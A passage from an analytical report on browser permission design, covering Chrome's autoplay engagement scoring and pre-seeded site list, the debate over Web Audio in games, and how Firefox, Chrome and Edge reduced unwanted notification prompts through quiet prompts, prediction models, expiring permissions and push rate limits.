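Google responded by changing the rule. In *Web Audio, Autoplay Policy and Games*, Greenaway and Choi describe the new version, in which Chrome automatically resumes a suspended context once the user has clicked on the page and the page tries to start a sound. Games start sounds constantly, so most of them recover within moments of the first click. The change fixed more than 80% of the broken sites that Google knew about, many of them reported by game developers, without any change to the sites' code. For the rest, Greenaway and Choi published a short script that the owner of a games website could add to its pages. Users could also exempt a site from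 the policy by adding it to an Allow list in Chrome's sound settings.

People disputed how much damage remained. *Intent to Ship* (Lamouri, 2018) announced the revised rule on Chromium's public developer mailing list and estimated its effect from Chrome's usage data. About 2.5% of page loads used Web Audio, 25% of audio contexts tried to play something, and the policy permanently blocked 33% of contexts. Multiplying these gives a worst case of about 0.2% of page loads. When frames from other origins were excluded, the blocked share fell to 17% and the worst case to 0.1%.

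Rick Byers, one of the reviewers who had to approve the change, called even 0.1% a large risk, since most changes that break websites affect around 0.0001% of page views. But he found that most of the sites involved were shops, news publishers and other ordinary sites, where people had told Google they did not want sound before they clicked. Of the 100 sites that used Web Audio most, only about 10% seemed to need it for their main purpose, as games do. On the most popular games sites, more than 80% of sessions eventually produced sound.

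Two other Google employees questioned the counting method. Raymond Toy found the 0.2% "rather disingenuous" and thought the 33% more important. Fernando Serboncini pointed out that counting page views gives popular pages more weight, so the change could break a much larger share of old, unmaintained work than the figure suggested. Ashley Gullen, whose company makes a game-building tool, added that someone may play a game for hours on one page view. Byers agreed about the games but defended the general method, because Google wants to protect the pages people actually visit.

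The revised rule resolves Foddy's objection for most games but not all. A game that still fails after the automatic fix stays silent for visitors who don't know about the Allow list, and the 80% figure comes from sites that people had reported. Page views are a poor measure of the value of a collection of old games, though they are a fair measure of the annoyance the policy was meant to reduce.

### Behaviour that authors could not predict

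Because the MEI differs from person to person, a page may play sound for its author but not for a visitor. An author who tests a game every day soon has a high score for it. Android Police quoted a developer who found that opening Chrome's debugging tools sometimes counted as interaction, so the fault disappeared when the developer tried to examine it.

A page can check whether its attempt to play a video succeeded, or whether a new audio context is running or suspended. Web developers can also test a page by starting Chrome with autoplay always allowed or with the MEI turned off. Beaufort's main advice was never to assume that a video will play. Developers can't know in advance whether a particular visitor's browser will allow sound. The design rationale promises sites "predictable behavior" only in the sense that a site controls its own sound once Chrome has allowed it.

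Gullen proposed a simpler rule, under which Chrome would switch on every suspended audio context at the user's first click, whatever the page's code did. This would have fully repaired old games. Lamouri replied that it gave sites too little control. Byers added that users would hear bursts of sound at odd moments, such as a second of music as they clicked a link to leave the page. Requiring developers to start the sound themselves would be worse at first, but might in time lead them to tie sound to a play button.

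That argument is strong for a news site but much weaker for a game, where the player expects music on the title screen. Gullen wanted to start the music as soon as the browser allowed it, but he couldn't find out when that was because there was no complete list of the user actions that counted. Google's lists left out game controllers. Byers was persuaded that browsers should notify a page when the user has activated it, but Chrome 71 went ahead with the policy before browsers provided that notification.

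Foddy also complained that Google had never properly announced the change. The September 2017 post had discussed only video, and Google added Web Audio to it later. Lamouri disagreed, pointing to several later notices and to a warning that Chrome had shown developers since the end of 2017. He doubted that another announcement would have reached people who had missed these. Byers saw some urgency, because websites that people found annoying had begun using Web Audio to get around the video rule. Foddy did not think this justified the timetable, which left developers about three weeks to test the new version.

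### The list for new users

A new user has no history, so every score starts at zero. If Chrome relied on the MEI alone, it would at first block every site from autoplaying sound, including those where nearly everyone wants it. Google therefore supplies a pre-seeded list of sites that may autoplay from the start. At launch, the list contained over 1,000 sites.

YouTube, which Google owns, is on the list. One developer quoted by Android Police called the policy a barrier to entry for anyone else publishing sound and video, because it restricted the developer's own website but not YouTube.

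Google replied that a program, rather than a person, picks the sites. According to Chromium's *Autoplay Pre-Seeding in Chrome*, the program adds a site when the habits of "a sizable majority" of its visitors have led their browsers to allow autoplay there. The test uses percentages and sets no traffic minimum, so a small site can qualify. The user's own habits then replace the list, typically within six to twenty visits.

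The known contents of the list fit this account fairly well. In 2025 Park found that it included YouTube and Rumble, a smaller video site, but not Twitch, TikTok or Instagram, so size alone does not decide which sites are listed. Park guessed that many people watch TikTok and Instagram muted or for less than seven seconds at a time, but could not explain Twitch's absence and asked whether Google applied other criteria. Nobody in the thread answered. Google has not said what percentage makes a "sizable majority", so outsiders cannot check the result.

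Even an honestly compiled list gives established sites an advantage. Chrome checks the list whenever a site's score isn't high and the user has visited the site fewer than 20 times, according to a comment in Chromium (2017). A listed site can therefore autoplay with sound on a user's first 20 visits, even if the user stops it every time. An unlisted site needs six playbacks first, so it can autoplay with sound on the seventh visit at the earliest. A site that opened last week can't be on the list, however much its visitors enjoy it, because too few of them have had time to build up a high score for it in their browsers.

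### Scores that feed themselves, and attention taken for consent

The monitoring code in Chromium (2017) checks a playback's length, sound and picture size before counting it towards the MEI, but not whether the user started it. Once a site may autoplay, its own autoplays can therefore keep its score up. For example, the site keeps its permission indefinitely if a reader needs eight seconds to find the pause button on one visit in five.

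Greenaway and Choi answered that a site's permission can lapse. Chrome withdraws it if the user stops the sound or closes the tab within seven seconds "over the course of several visits". Under the formula, the number of visits required depends on how long the history is. A site with six playbacks in 20 visits loses its permission after 11 more visits without a playback. A site where the user listened on each of 60 visits would lose it only after 241, since 60/301 is the first ratio of playbacks to visits below 0.2. The user can remove the permission much faster by clearing the browsing history.

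Sites without permission can still earn it. If a visitor presses play or unmutes a video, then listens for more than seven seconds, that also counts toward the site's score. Chrome also began including Web Audio in the score one version before it restored the rule for games, so that people's favourite games could build up a score first.

The MEI also treats playback as evidence that a person wanted to listen. Chromium's developers called deliberate playback only a "moderately strong" signal, and noted that a site could hijack a click and play sound on a computer with no speakers. Playback that starts by itself is weaker evidence still, because a person may let a video play while scrolling down to the article, or may have left the room. By Google's own figures, many people had silenced an autoplay within six seconds. The MEI's threshold is seven seconds, so anyone slightly slower to react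 looks like a willing listener.

Christopher Sidell, a participant in Lamouri's thread, also objected to the use of clicks. A site can show visitors a box inviting them to subscribe, then start a video when they click to close it. Sidell preferred Firefox's approach, which let the user choose to allow autoplay on a site. A developer of video-call software had made a similar request, asking for a way for sites to request permission to play sound. Lamouri replied that the Chrome team was not considering it, but that Chrome would allow autoplay while a page was using the microphone or camera, as it would be during a call.

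On messaging sites, Chrome's prediction could contradict what the user had said they wanted. The sound such a site makes when a message arrives is too short to count as a playback, so the site's score stays at zero however much the user relies on it. After a restart, the user had to click in each chat tab before it could make a sound again. In February 2019, Michaela Merz suggested that any site with permission to send notifications should also be allowed to play sounds of up to three seconds, because its users had already said that they wanted it to get their attention. Nobody from the Chrome team replied in the thread.

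## 2019–2024: Notification prompts, from asking everyone to predicting refusals

Notifications can appear after a person has left a site, so the web standard for them requires permission. Browsers that adopted the feature, including Chrome in 2015, asked users for that permission in a prompt. A click can show that someone wants a window now, and past listening can suggest that they want sound now, but neither shows whether they want to hear from a site next week.

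Asking users for permission works only if they read the question, understand it and have some reason to answer it. When they do, the browser doesn't have to guess, and users who receive messages have agreed to them. By 2019, browser makers had figures from more than a billion notification prompts, and people had refused or ignored nearly all of them. Firefox responded by making sites wait for a click before asking. Chrome began to predict who would refuse and to show them a much less visible prompt.

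### People who didn't read the question

Evidence of the problem existed before browsers had notifications. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that Android phones then showed before a user installed an app. It listed everything the app would be able to use, such as the camera or the call log, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Google did not review apps in advance, so this screen was an important protection against bad ones.

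In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People often overstate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched users install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess, four looked at the permissions. Ten didn't look but knew the list was there, and the other ten had never noticed it.

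Few people understood the permissions either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 3% got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, though about half the answers were at least partly right. Some people seem to have read only the large headings. One permission let an app place phone calls and appeared under "Services that cost you money". Thirty people knew it allowed calls, but 27 thought it allowed charges to their credit card.

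Repetition made people pay less attention. About 90% of apps displayed such a list, and three of the ten people who knew about it but didn't look at it said they used to look. One participant had stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many of them did.

Still, a fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe cancelling an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this careful minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. Browsers later used other people's decisions more directly.

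### What people did with notification prompts

A browser prompt should work better than Android's list because it covers one capability and appears when the site requests it. It does for some capabilities, such as the camera and microphone. Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox* (2019) reported that people accepted about 85% of prompts for these. Someone who has just joined a video call expects the prompt and knows why the site needs access.

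Notification prompts had no such context. Firefox Beta showed about 18 million of them between 25 December 2018 and 24 January 2019, and users accepted fewer than 3%. Almost 19% of the prompts led users to leave the site immediately.

The figures for the ordinary release were worse. Mozilla counted 1.45 billion notification prompts during one month of Firefox 63. Users accepted 23.66 million of them, or 1.6%, and clicked "Not Now" on about 500 million.

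Sites kept asking because a refusal did them almost no harm. In *Require user gestures for push notifications*, a discussion in Mozilla's bug tracker, one participant compared the practice to spam, where a sender who asks often enough gets a few acceptances. Some sites darkened the whole page, with an arrow pointing to the prompt, until the visitor agreed.

Mozilla then ran two studies. In April 2019, Nightly, its daily test version, began to refuse any notification request that did not follow a click or key press. For the second study, Mozilla recorded how a random 0.1% of users of the ordinary release answered prompts, without changing what they saw. That study ran on Firefox 68 from 6 August to 10 September 2019, according to Mozilla's *Pref-Flip* entry.

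Users in the release study accepted about 1% of notification prompts and actively denied 48%. But when a site's first prompt followed a click or key press, existing users accepted 24% and new users 56%. Mozilla separated the two groups because existing users have usually already allowed the sites they care about, so more of their remaining requests are ones they would refuse. In Nightly, where the browser required a click or key press before showing a prompt, people allowed 52% of first requests.

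These percentages don't show that a click makes people want notifications. The 1% acceptance rate covers all prompts, including repeated ones, while the 24% and 56% cover only first prompts. Sites that waited for a click were also unusual, and many of them probably had a button offering notifications, which only interested people would press. Attaching the request to any click on the page wouldn't necessarily produce the same results.

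The evidence on repeated prompts is stronger. Under the old rules, a site could ask again each time the user opened it in a new tab, on the assumption that people might need several visits to decide. Mozilla's *Default to "Never Allow" for notification permission prompt denials* reports that in Nightly, users who had denied or ignored one prompt from a site accepted the next 14% of the time. After ten or more, they accepted less than 1% of the time. In the release study, about 85% of acceptances came from people who had never clicked "Not Now" for that site.

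### Firefox waits for a click

Mozilla made two changes as a result. One, in Firefox 70, replaced "Not Now" with "Never" as the default way to decline, so one click stopped a site from asking again. A user who ignored the prompt could still see it on a later visit. Mozilla's Johann Hofmann accepted that ignoring a prompt amounted to denying it, but thought limiting every site to a single prompt would be too strict.

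From Firefox 72, a site could trigger the notification prompt only after the user had clicked, tapped or pressed a key. If the site requested permission earlier, Firefox showed a small icon in the address bar that the user could click to open the prompt. According to Mozilla's *Upcoming notification permission changes in Firefox 72*, the early request failed at once, but if the user later allowed notifications through the icon, the page's code could detect the change and start sending them.

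The second change looked risky to Mozilla's programmers. Fewer than 1% of requests in the beta version followed a user's action, so Hofmann reckoned the rule would break 99% of them, an unprecedented share. Mozilla had accepted breaking about 20% of active uses when it restricted location requests in Firefox to encrypted pages. Ehsan Akhgari, another Mozilla programmer, thought the comparison too pessimistic, because users notice when a map can't get their location but can carry on reading a page if they miss a notification prompt. It also helped that Safari had already introduced the same requirement, so sites would have to adapt anyway.

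The two men also disagreed about how to measure success. Hofmann wanted to raise the percentage of people who answered "Allow" while keeping the total number of prompts high, so that many sites could still use the feature. Akhgari asked why Mozilla should aim for more acceptances at all. He imagined a junk news page that shows its prompt when a visitor clicks anywhere on the page, even by accident while hurrying to leave. The site has followed the click rule, but the visitor never wants to hear from it. Akhgari argued that the better goal for an annoyance was to remove prompts that users would certainly refuse. Another participant defended the acceptance rate as a way to detect abuse, since a feature that people accept 1% of the time is probably reaching them in the wrong way.

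Mozilla had considered a rule based on how often someone had visited a site, but chose to require a click because both users and web developers could understand it. Site owners could also comply easily by making the request when someone clicked a button. The rule encouraged them to explain on the page, before the browser asked for permission, what they wanted to send. A click rule is more predictable than a history rule such as Chrome's Media Engagement Index (MEI), but it treats someone who has refused fifty sites in a row like someone who has never refused any.

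### Chrome's quiet prompt

Google began with a larger study of the same problem. *“Shhh...be quiet!”* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 800 million responses to Chrome's notification prompts from over 300 million users. Notifications accounted for 74% of all permission prompts. Users granted 10% of notification prompts on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones.

Prompt design partly explains the gap between the platforms. On a computer, people could keep reading with the prompt open, and the average user dismissed or ignored nearly three-quarters of prompts. On Android, the prompt covered the page until the user answered, and the average user denied 54% and granted 23%. Some Android users may have granted permission because it was the quickest way to reach the page, so a higher grant rate doesn't necessarily mean that more people wanted notifications.

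But Google couldn't stop showing the prompts altogether, because 20% of desktop users and 30% of Android users granted at least one during the ten-day study. Google therefore designed a quiet prompt. On desktop, an animated, crossed-out bell appeared in the address bar, and on Android, a narrow bar appeared that left the page usable. Users could open either one and allow notifications.

Before releasing the quiet prompt, Google tested five designs on small random groups of Chrome beta users in September 2019. Each group saw its quiet design for every notification request. Compared with the ordinary prompt, grants fell by 79% with the most visible design and by up to 98% with the others. Some of the people who would have granted permission through the ordinary prompt presumably wanted the notifications.

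So Google restricted the quiet prompt to cases where a grant was unlikely anyway. Chromium Blog's *Introducing quieter permission UI for notifications* (2020) announced it for Chrome 80, with three ways to activate it:

- The user could choose quiet prompts for all sites in the settings.
- Chrome switched to quiet prompts on every site after the user had denied three in a row within 28 days, which applied to 14% of desktop users and 28% of Android users.
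- Chrome used a quiet prompt on any site that visitors had refused unusually often.

For the third, Google divided denials by denials plus grants, leaving out people who closed or ignored the prompt. If 10 of 100 visitors allow notifications, 15 deny them and 75 do neither, the rate is 15/25, or 60%. Google listed a site if it had shown at least 1,000 prompts in 28 days and its rate was above 49% and among the highest 5% of sites over a sustained period. The first lists contained about 500 sites for desktop and 2,000 for Android.

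Quiet prompts would give Google little evidence that a site on the list had improved. To give sites a way off the list, Chrome continued to show the ordinary prompt to a random 30% of each site's visitors and calculated the site's figure from them. Google also began publishing each site's rates so that owners could see how visitors responded, according to Chrome for Developers' *Adding notification permission data to the Chrome User Experience Report*. Later in 2020, Chrome extended quiet prompts to sites that tricked or forced people into agreeing, for example by withholding a page until they did, according to Chromium Blog's *Protecting Chrome users from abusive notifications* (2020).

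### The test on 40 million users

From 7 to 16 March 2020, Google compared two random groups of users of Chrome's ordinary release, more than 40 million people in all. One group saw only ordinary prompts. The other got quiet prompts when one of the conditions applied. Bilogrevic and colleagues concluded that the quiet prompts reduced denials by 22.5% on desktop and 30% on Android, while grants fell by 3.7% and 5%.

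In their detailed results, the same researchers attach the two denial figures to the opposite platforms from those in that summary. The rates they report also show that the size of each reduction depends on whether one averages over users or over sites.

| Average taken over | Platform | Grant rate, without and with quiet prompts | Reduction | Denial rate, without and with quiet prompts | Reduction |
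|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Desktop | 10.0% and 9.8% | 2% | 14.5% and 11.5% | 21% |
| Users | Android | 20.1% and 19.1% | 5% | 56.1% and 38.5% | 31% |
| Sites | Desktop | 13.6% and 13.1% | 4% | 14.0% and 9.8% | 30% |
| Sites | Android | 29.8% and 27.1% | 9% | 51.6% and 31.0% | 40% |

Denials fell much more than grants on every measure, so the main conclusion holds. But the average site on Android lost 9% of its grants, more than the 5% limit Google gave for harm to sites.

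The losses are small compared with those in the beta test mainly because most people in the second group still got ordinary prompts. Those who got quiet ones had usually refused several sites already, or were visiting a site that most people refuse. Many Android users who would have denied a request ignored it instead, and the average share of ignored prompts rose from 4% to 20%. People who ignored the small bar were spared a decision, as intended, but the data can't show whether they saw it.

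### Edge makes every prompt quiet

Microsoft used the same code to give every user quiet prompts on every site. *Reducing distractions with quiet notification requests* (2020) announced the change for Edge 84. A bell labelled "Notifications blocked" appeared in the address bar, and users who wanted the old prompts back had to change a setting.

Complaints about unwanted notifications largely stopped. But Microsoft (2021) also found that fewer people were accepting notifications on popular sites where the acceptance rate had been high. Some users couldn't work out how to turn them on, and others didn't understand why they weren't getting notifications from their favourite sites. The ordinary prompt had evidently been useful to these people, even though most prompts annoyed most users.

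Starting with Edge 88, Microsoft therefore chose which prompt to show by scoring each site on how other users had responded. Clicking "Block" raised the score most, closing or ignoring the prompt raised it less, and clicking "Allow" kept it low. If a site's score exceeded a threshold, Edge showed a quiet prompt. Like Google, Microsoft still occasionally showed the full prompt on high-scoring sites so that they could recover.

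Edge also kept some rules for individual users. It showed quiet prompts to anyone who blocked three requests in a row on different sites. If a user closed a site's prompt three times in a row, or ignored it four times, Edge blocked that site's notifications.

A site score solves the problem for popular calendar and messaging sites, but it can be wrong for someone with unusual tastes. If nearly everyone refuses notifications from a small local newspaper, a reader who wants them still gets a quiet prompt, regardless of what that reader has accepted on other sites.

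### How Chrome's predictor works

Chrome's first conditions were accurate but rarely applied. The list of sites covered only 1–3% of notification requests. The rule about three denials affected more people, but it was permanent, whatever they did afterwards. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes its replacement, a small neural network that estimates how likely a user is to grant a notification or location request.

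The predictor uses these inputs:

- whether the request is for notifications or location
- the shares of full prompts that the user granted, denied, dismissed and ignored over the last 28 days, both for that permission and for all permissions together
- the number of full prompts the user saw in that time, counted in bands up to "20 or more"
- whether the user clicked or pressed a key in the five seconds before the request
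- whether the device is a computer or a phone

Google trains the model on records from users who have agreed to share both usage reports and the addresses of pages they visit. Chrome runs the model on each user's device. It rounds the shares to one decimal place so that a set of inputs is less likely to identify someone. Together with the bands, the rounding reduced the chance that a set of inputs was unique to one person from 2.5% to 0.2%, and Chrome still chose the same prompt more than 99% of the time.

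None of the inputs describes the site. A user who has denied most requests this month will probably get a quiet prompt from both a spam page and an office calendar. Harbach and colleagues found that even people who usually refused were more likely to grant permission on a small sample of 15 popular sites. They regarded the lack of site data as a weakness and suggested adding each site's record to the inputs.

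Google tuned the model for a precision of at least 95%, meaning that users would have granted no more than five of every 100 requests that Chrome made quiet if they had seen the full prompt. Google chose this target so that no site would lose more than about 5% of its grants, but the target doesn't guarantee that. If users would grant only 10% of a site's requests, Chrome could meet the target and still make quiet nearly half of the requests they would have granted.

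When a site requests notifications or location, Chrome chooses a prompt in four steps:

1. If the site is among those with the lowest grant rates for that permission, show the quietest prompt, a small icon with no text.
2. Otherwise, if the user has chosen quiet prompts in the settings, show a quiet prompt.
3. Otherwise, if the user has seen at least four full prompts in the last 28 days and the predictor considers a grant very unlikely, show a quiet prompt.
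4. Otherwise, show the full prompt.

The minimum of four prompts limits the predictor to people who see about one a week or more. Someone who rarely sees a prompt loses little by answering it, and has given the predictor little data.

The predictor can make a request quiet but can't grant one, so a person who always allows notifications still has to click "Allow" on the next site. At worst, a mistake makes someone miss notifications they would have liked, and they can still turn them on later. With a camera or a payment, wrongly guessing that the user would say yes could do far more damage, and this evidence does not cover such guesses.

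### What 99% precision leaves out

Harbach and colleagues tested the system on more than 20 million requests from desktop users in June 2023. The predictor made the choice for 43% of notification requests and made 96% of those quiet. Users granted about 1% of the quiet ones, so the measured precision was 99%. In a thousand notification requests, the predictor would make the choice for about 430 and make about 413 of them quiet, and users would grant about 4 of the quiet ones.

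| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Sites request permission to send notifications | 1,000 |
| Chrome chooses the prompt without using the predictor | 570 |
| The predictor makes the choice | 430 |
| Of those 430, Chrome shows the full prompt | 17 |
| Of those 430, Chrome shows a quiet prompt | 413 |
| Of those 413, the user grants the request anyway | 4 |

More than four of the 413 people may have wanted notifications. Chrome counts its prediction as correct if the user doesn't grant the request, but the quiet prompt itself makes a grant less likely. Someone who would have clicked "Allow" on a full prompt but doesn't notice the icon counts as a correctly predicted refusal. If Chrome had hidden the prompt completely, nobody could have granted the request and the precision would have been 100%.

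The 95% target is a better guide because it comes from full prompts, which are hard to miss. If the model barely meets that target, about 21 of the 413 people would have granted the request on a full prompt. Four found the quiet prompt and granted the request, so as many as 17 may have missed notifications they would have accepted. The beta test results are similar, since the animated bell reduced grants by 79%, which would turn about 20 grants into four. But that test involved beta users and an older design, so the agreement may be partly luck.

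Harbach and colleagues acknowledge that the low visibility of the quiet prompt explains the difference between the 95% and the 99%. Even so, losing 17 grants in 413 requests is a small drawback compared with sparing nearly 400 people a prompt they would have refused. Some of the lost grants would also have been mistakes, since people sometimes click "Allow" just to dismiss a prompt. The harm depends on which sites' notifications were lost, and the figures don't distinguish meeting reminders from shopping offers.

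The predictor acted less often on location requests. It made the choice for 24% of them and used a quiet prompt in 81% of those cases, again with a measured precision of 99%.

A system like this can also reinforce its own decisions. A new user who refuses the first few prompts might get only quiet ones afterwards, with no chance to show a change of mind. The 28-day limit prevents this. The predictor counts only full prompts, and as old ones expire, the count drops below four and full prompts return. Chrome also ignores the prediction in a random share of cases, so at least 15–30% of requests still produce full prompts, which Google can use to train the next version.

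### What users thought of it

Click statistics can't show whether people approve of a browser answering for them. In March 2023, Google invited desktop users to take a short survey roughly five seconds after Chrome showed them a quiet prompt. It kept 13,109 completed responses from 156 countries. Only 1.3% of those invited took part, and about half of the participants quit before the end, so the people who answered may not be typical.

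Google divided the questions between two surveys. In the first, with about 6,500 respondents, 84% found Chrome's action at least moderately helpful, including 66% who found it very or extremely helpful. 24% felt at least moderately uneasy, including 10% who felt very or extremely uneasy. The most common reason people gave for their unease was that they wanted more control, and some said that Chrome should ask first.

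Few respondents understood why Chrome had blocked the request. Harbach and colleagues judged that 22% had a reasonable idea, and 46% said they didn't know. The 22% may be too high, because it seems to combine the 7% who thought Chrome considered them uninterested with the 14% who thought Chrome considered the site dangerous, and the predictor does not assess danger. Respondents rated helpfulness after Google had told them the real reason, so the ratings measure approval of an explained decision, whereas Chrome gave most people no such explanation in ordinary use.

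The reason Google gave may also have affected how people felt. Among people shown a quiet notification prompt, 30% felt at least moderately uneasy when Chrome said it had acted "based on your past choices", compared with 18% when it said that most people block the request or that the site's notifications may be disruptive. People may prefer a browser that relies on other users' behavior to one that analyzes their own. But the second group were also visiting sites with worse records, where almost anyone would welcome the block.

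The second survey's results are less favorable to Google. In it, 25% of respondents said they were very or extremely likely to allow the site's request, although users grant only about 1% of quiet prompts. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's intentions differ from what they do, a familiar finding in privacy research. That is plausible, since saying "likely" in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act. But 51% of respondents across both surveys had not noticed the request until Google asked about it. And when respondents to the second survey had to choose what they would try first to allow the request, only 40% picked something that would have helped.

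The share of people who want what Chrome hides from them is therefore probably between 1% and 25%. The 5% error limit is still the best estimate because it is based on what people did when they could see the question. Google planned to make the quiet prompt easier to understand by changing its label from "Notifications blocked" to "Use notifications?", since the old wording suggested that the decision had already been made.

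### Versions that read the page

Later versions take the site into account. According to Chromium's technical documentation, *Permissions Prediction Service*, Chrome can now ask Google's servers to estimate how likely the user is to grant a permission. It sends totals of the user's past decisions, the kind of action that preceded the permission request, and the site's origin. Chrome uses a quiet prompt only if a grant is "very unlikely".

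Newer models on the user's device can first score how relevant the permission is to the page. One uses a picture of the page, and two more recent ones also use a numerical summary of its text, which currently works only in English. A calendar with a button for meeting reminders should get a higher score for notifications than a recipe page that requests them. Chrome sends the score to the server as one more input, but not the page's contents. Google also tested a version with Gemini Nano, its small language model for personal devices, according to TechRadar's *Despise internet pop-ups?*.

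These versions address the main fault of the 2024 predictor, but they need more information about the user. The server receives the identity of the site making the request, so Chrome uses the server only for people who have agreed to send Google the addresses of pages they visit. Everyone else gets the older model, which runs entirely on the device and uses no information about the site. If the server doesn't respond, Chrome shows the normal prompt. Chromium's documentation gives no accuracy figures for the newer models, so it is unclear how many wanted requests they have kept from getting the quiet prompt.

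## 2023–2026: Permissions that expire and request buttons the browser controls

Most of the rules described so far apply when a site makes a request. Once a user had clicked "Allow", the site usually kept the permission until the user removed it in the settings. Kochman (2026) points out in *Increasing web push notification value with rate limits* that a site may start sending far more notifications after it gets permission, or may have tricked the user into agreeing. A better prompt can do nothing about the first problem and only a little about the second.

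From 2023, Google therefore added rules to Chrome that shorten, remove or slow down permissions after users grant them. It also developed a button that sites can place on their pages but whose wording the browser controls, so that a click is better evidence of consent.

### Permission for one visit

Before Chrome 116, released in 2023, a permission prompt offered only "Allow" and "Block", and both were permanent. Someone who wanted to use a shop's branch finder just once had to share their location with the shop permanently, refuse permanently, or close the prompt and see it again later. *One-time permissions in Chrome* reports Google's finding that people often weren't ready to make a lasting decision because they didn't yet know what they would get in return. Chrome added a third choice, "Allow this time", for location, camera and microphone on desktop computers. The option came to Android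 in 2024 (Kamau, 2024, *New safety features in Chrome for more protection*).

A one-time grant ends when the user closes or leaves the page, after 16 hours, or after the page has spent five minutes in the background. The five minutes start only once the page has stopped using the camera or microphone. If someone allows the camera for a video call at nine in the morning and switches to another tab to take notes, the call continues and Chrome marks its tab with a red dot. The grant ends at one the next morning even if the call is still running. Chrome cuts off location access, however, as soon as the user switches tabs, and restores it if they return within five minutes.

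Other browsers made the temporary grant the default. In Firefox 115, a user had to tick a box to make any of the three permissions last. Safari 16 shared the user's location only until they moved to another page, or for 24 hours if they ticked a box. Google warned site owners that its new option might make people more willing to try a feature but less willing to grant permanent access.

### Permissions that people have stopped using

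A permanent grant can outlast the user's interest in a site. Android has removed permissions from unused apps since version 11, according to Android Authority. In December 2023, Google's *New performance and safety features are coming to Chrome* announced a similar rule for websites. According to Chromium's code (2025), Chrome removes a site's permissions when the user hasn't visited it for 60 days. If the user then clicks "Allow again", Chrome stops removing that site's permissions automatically.

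Mozilla has a much slower version, so far only in Firefox Nightly. Mozilla's *Unused Permission Expiry* sets the limit at 13 months without a click or key press on the site. If Firefox has no record of when the user last did either, it keeps the permission. Someone who uses a site's camera once a year for a medical consultation would keep the permission in Firefox but lose it in Chrome, where they would have to answer one extra prompt.

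Not visiting a site for a long time is good evidence that someone no longer needs it to have camera access, since a site can use the camera only while its page is open. It is weaker evidence about notifications, which people may want so that they don't have to visit the site. Chrome's rule for unvisited sites did not at first cover notifications. Google removed notification permission only from sites that its Safe Browsing service found to be deceiving users into granting it. Google also added an "Unsubscribe" button to each notification on Pixel phones, which Kamau says reduced notifications on those phones by 30%.

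### Notifications from sites that people ignore

Agarwal reports in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that users interact with less than 1% of all notifications. In October 2025, Google extended automatic removal to notifications and added a second condition. Chrome now removes the permission if the user rarely engages with the site and the site also sends many notifications. A site that sends one storm warning a month keeps its permission even if the user never opens it. Installed web apps are exempt.

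The code of Chromium (2025) shows how a removal proceeds:

1. Chrome considers only permissions that the user granted, so it leaves alone those set by an office administrator.
2. It checks whether the site's general engagement score is at or below a ceiling, and whether the site's average daily number of notifications is at or above a floor.
3. If both are true, Chrome marks the permission for removal, but the site can go on sending.
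4. At a later check, Chrome cancels the mark if either condition no longer holds. If both still hold and a waiting period has passed, it removes the permission.

Chrome tells the user about the removal. The user can restore the permission in Safety Check, the page where Chrome lists such changes, or by visiting the site and turning notifications on again. A site restored in Safety Check is exempt from the rule for 365 days, and one restored elsewhere is exempt for 90 days. Users can also switch the rule off.

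Agarwal reports, without giving figures, that tests significantly reduced the number of notifications with only a minimal change in total clicks, and that sites sending fewer notifications got more clicks. Clicks also don't measure all of a notification's value, since someone can read a football score on a locked phone without touching it. The results are good evidence that people lost few notifications they would have opened, but they don't show how many of the lost notifications people would have read without opening.

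### A month under the push limits

Removal works user by user. In January 2026, Google began to limit sites as well, by slowing down the push messages that a site's server sends to Chrome users when its pages are closed. Chrome's developers calculate three measures for each site every day:

- the number of push messages the site sends, relative to the time users spend on it
- the number of permission prompts it shows, relative to the same time
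- how much users engage with it, based on the engagement score and the minutes its pages spend in the foreground

A site that sends many messages to people who hardly use it counts as disruptive. Google may then limit it, but never to fewer than 1,000 messages a minute. Google's server rejects messages over the limit with HTTP 429 ("Too Many Requests"). The limit lasts one day after the first disruptive day, seven days after the second, and 14 days after the third and any later one. The count resets after 42 consecutive days without disruptive behaviour. Kochman gives no cut-offs for the three measures and expects the details to change.

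Consider a shopping site with three disruptive days in a month, assuming that each limit starts the next day.

| Day | What the site does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First disruptive day | Limit on day 2 |
| 2–4 | Behaves | No limit on days 3 and 4 |
| 5 | Second disruptive day | Limit on days 6–12 |
| 6–14 | Behaves | No limit on days 13 and 14 |
| 15 | Third disruptive day | Limit on days 16–29 |
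| 16–30 | Behaves | No limit on day 30, but the count stays at three |

Three disruptive days have put the site under a limit for a total of 22 days. If it has no more disruptive days, its count returns to zero after day 57. If it has another on day 40, it is limited for 14 more days, and the 42 days start again.

The limit affects sites with larger audiences more. At 1,000 messages a minute, a site with 30,000 subscribers can still reach them all in half an hour. If the shopping site has three million, sending one message to everybody takes 50 hours. An advert for a six-hour sale would reach only 360,000 of them in time. The limit barely slows a small site that pesters a few thousand people, but the removal rule can stop it altogether. A site can still show notifications while its page is open, because the limit covers only push messages.

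### Fewer notifications, and a prompt that goes away

*The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Google's measures had reduced notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day in that year alone. The figure combines all the measures, including push limits, removals, and the detection of networks of sites that coordinate abusive notifications, so nobody can credit the reduction to one rule. Google did not give a total for comparison or say how many of the eliminated notifications people would have wanted.

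*Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026) describes one of the newest changes to the request itself. From Chrome 155, the ordinary notification prompt on Android no longer covers the page, and it disappears if the user does nothing. The site then receives the answer "default", meaning that the user has made no decision. Users can subscribe later from Chrome's Site Controls menu, but the site benefits only if its code watches for a change in the permission instead of checking it once. In Google's tests, people understood the new prompt about as well as the old one, and it got in their way much less.

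### Low engagement as a reason for a limit

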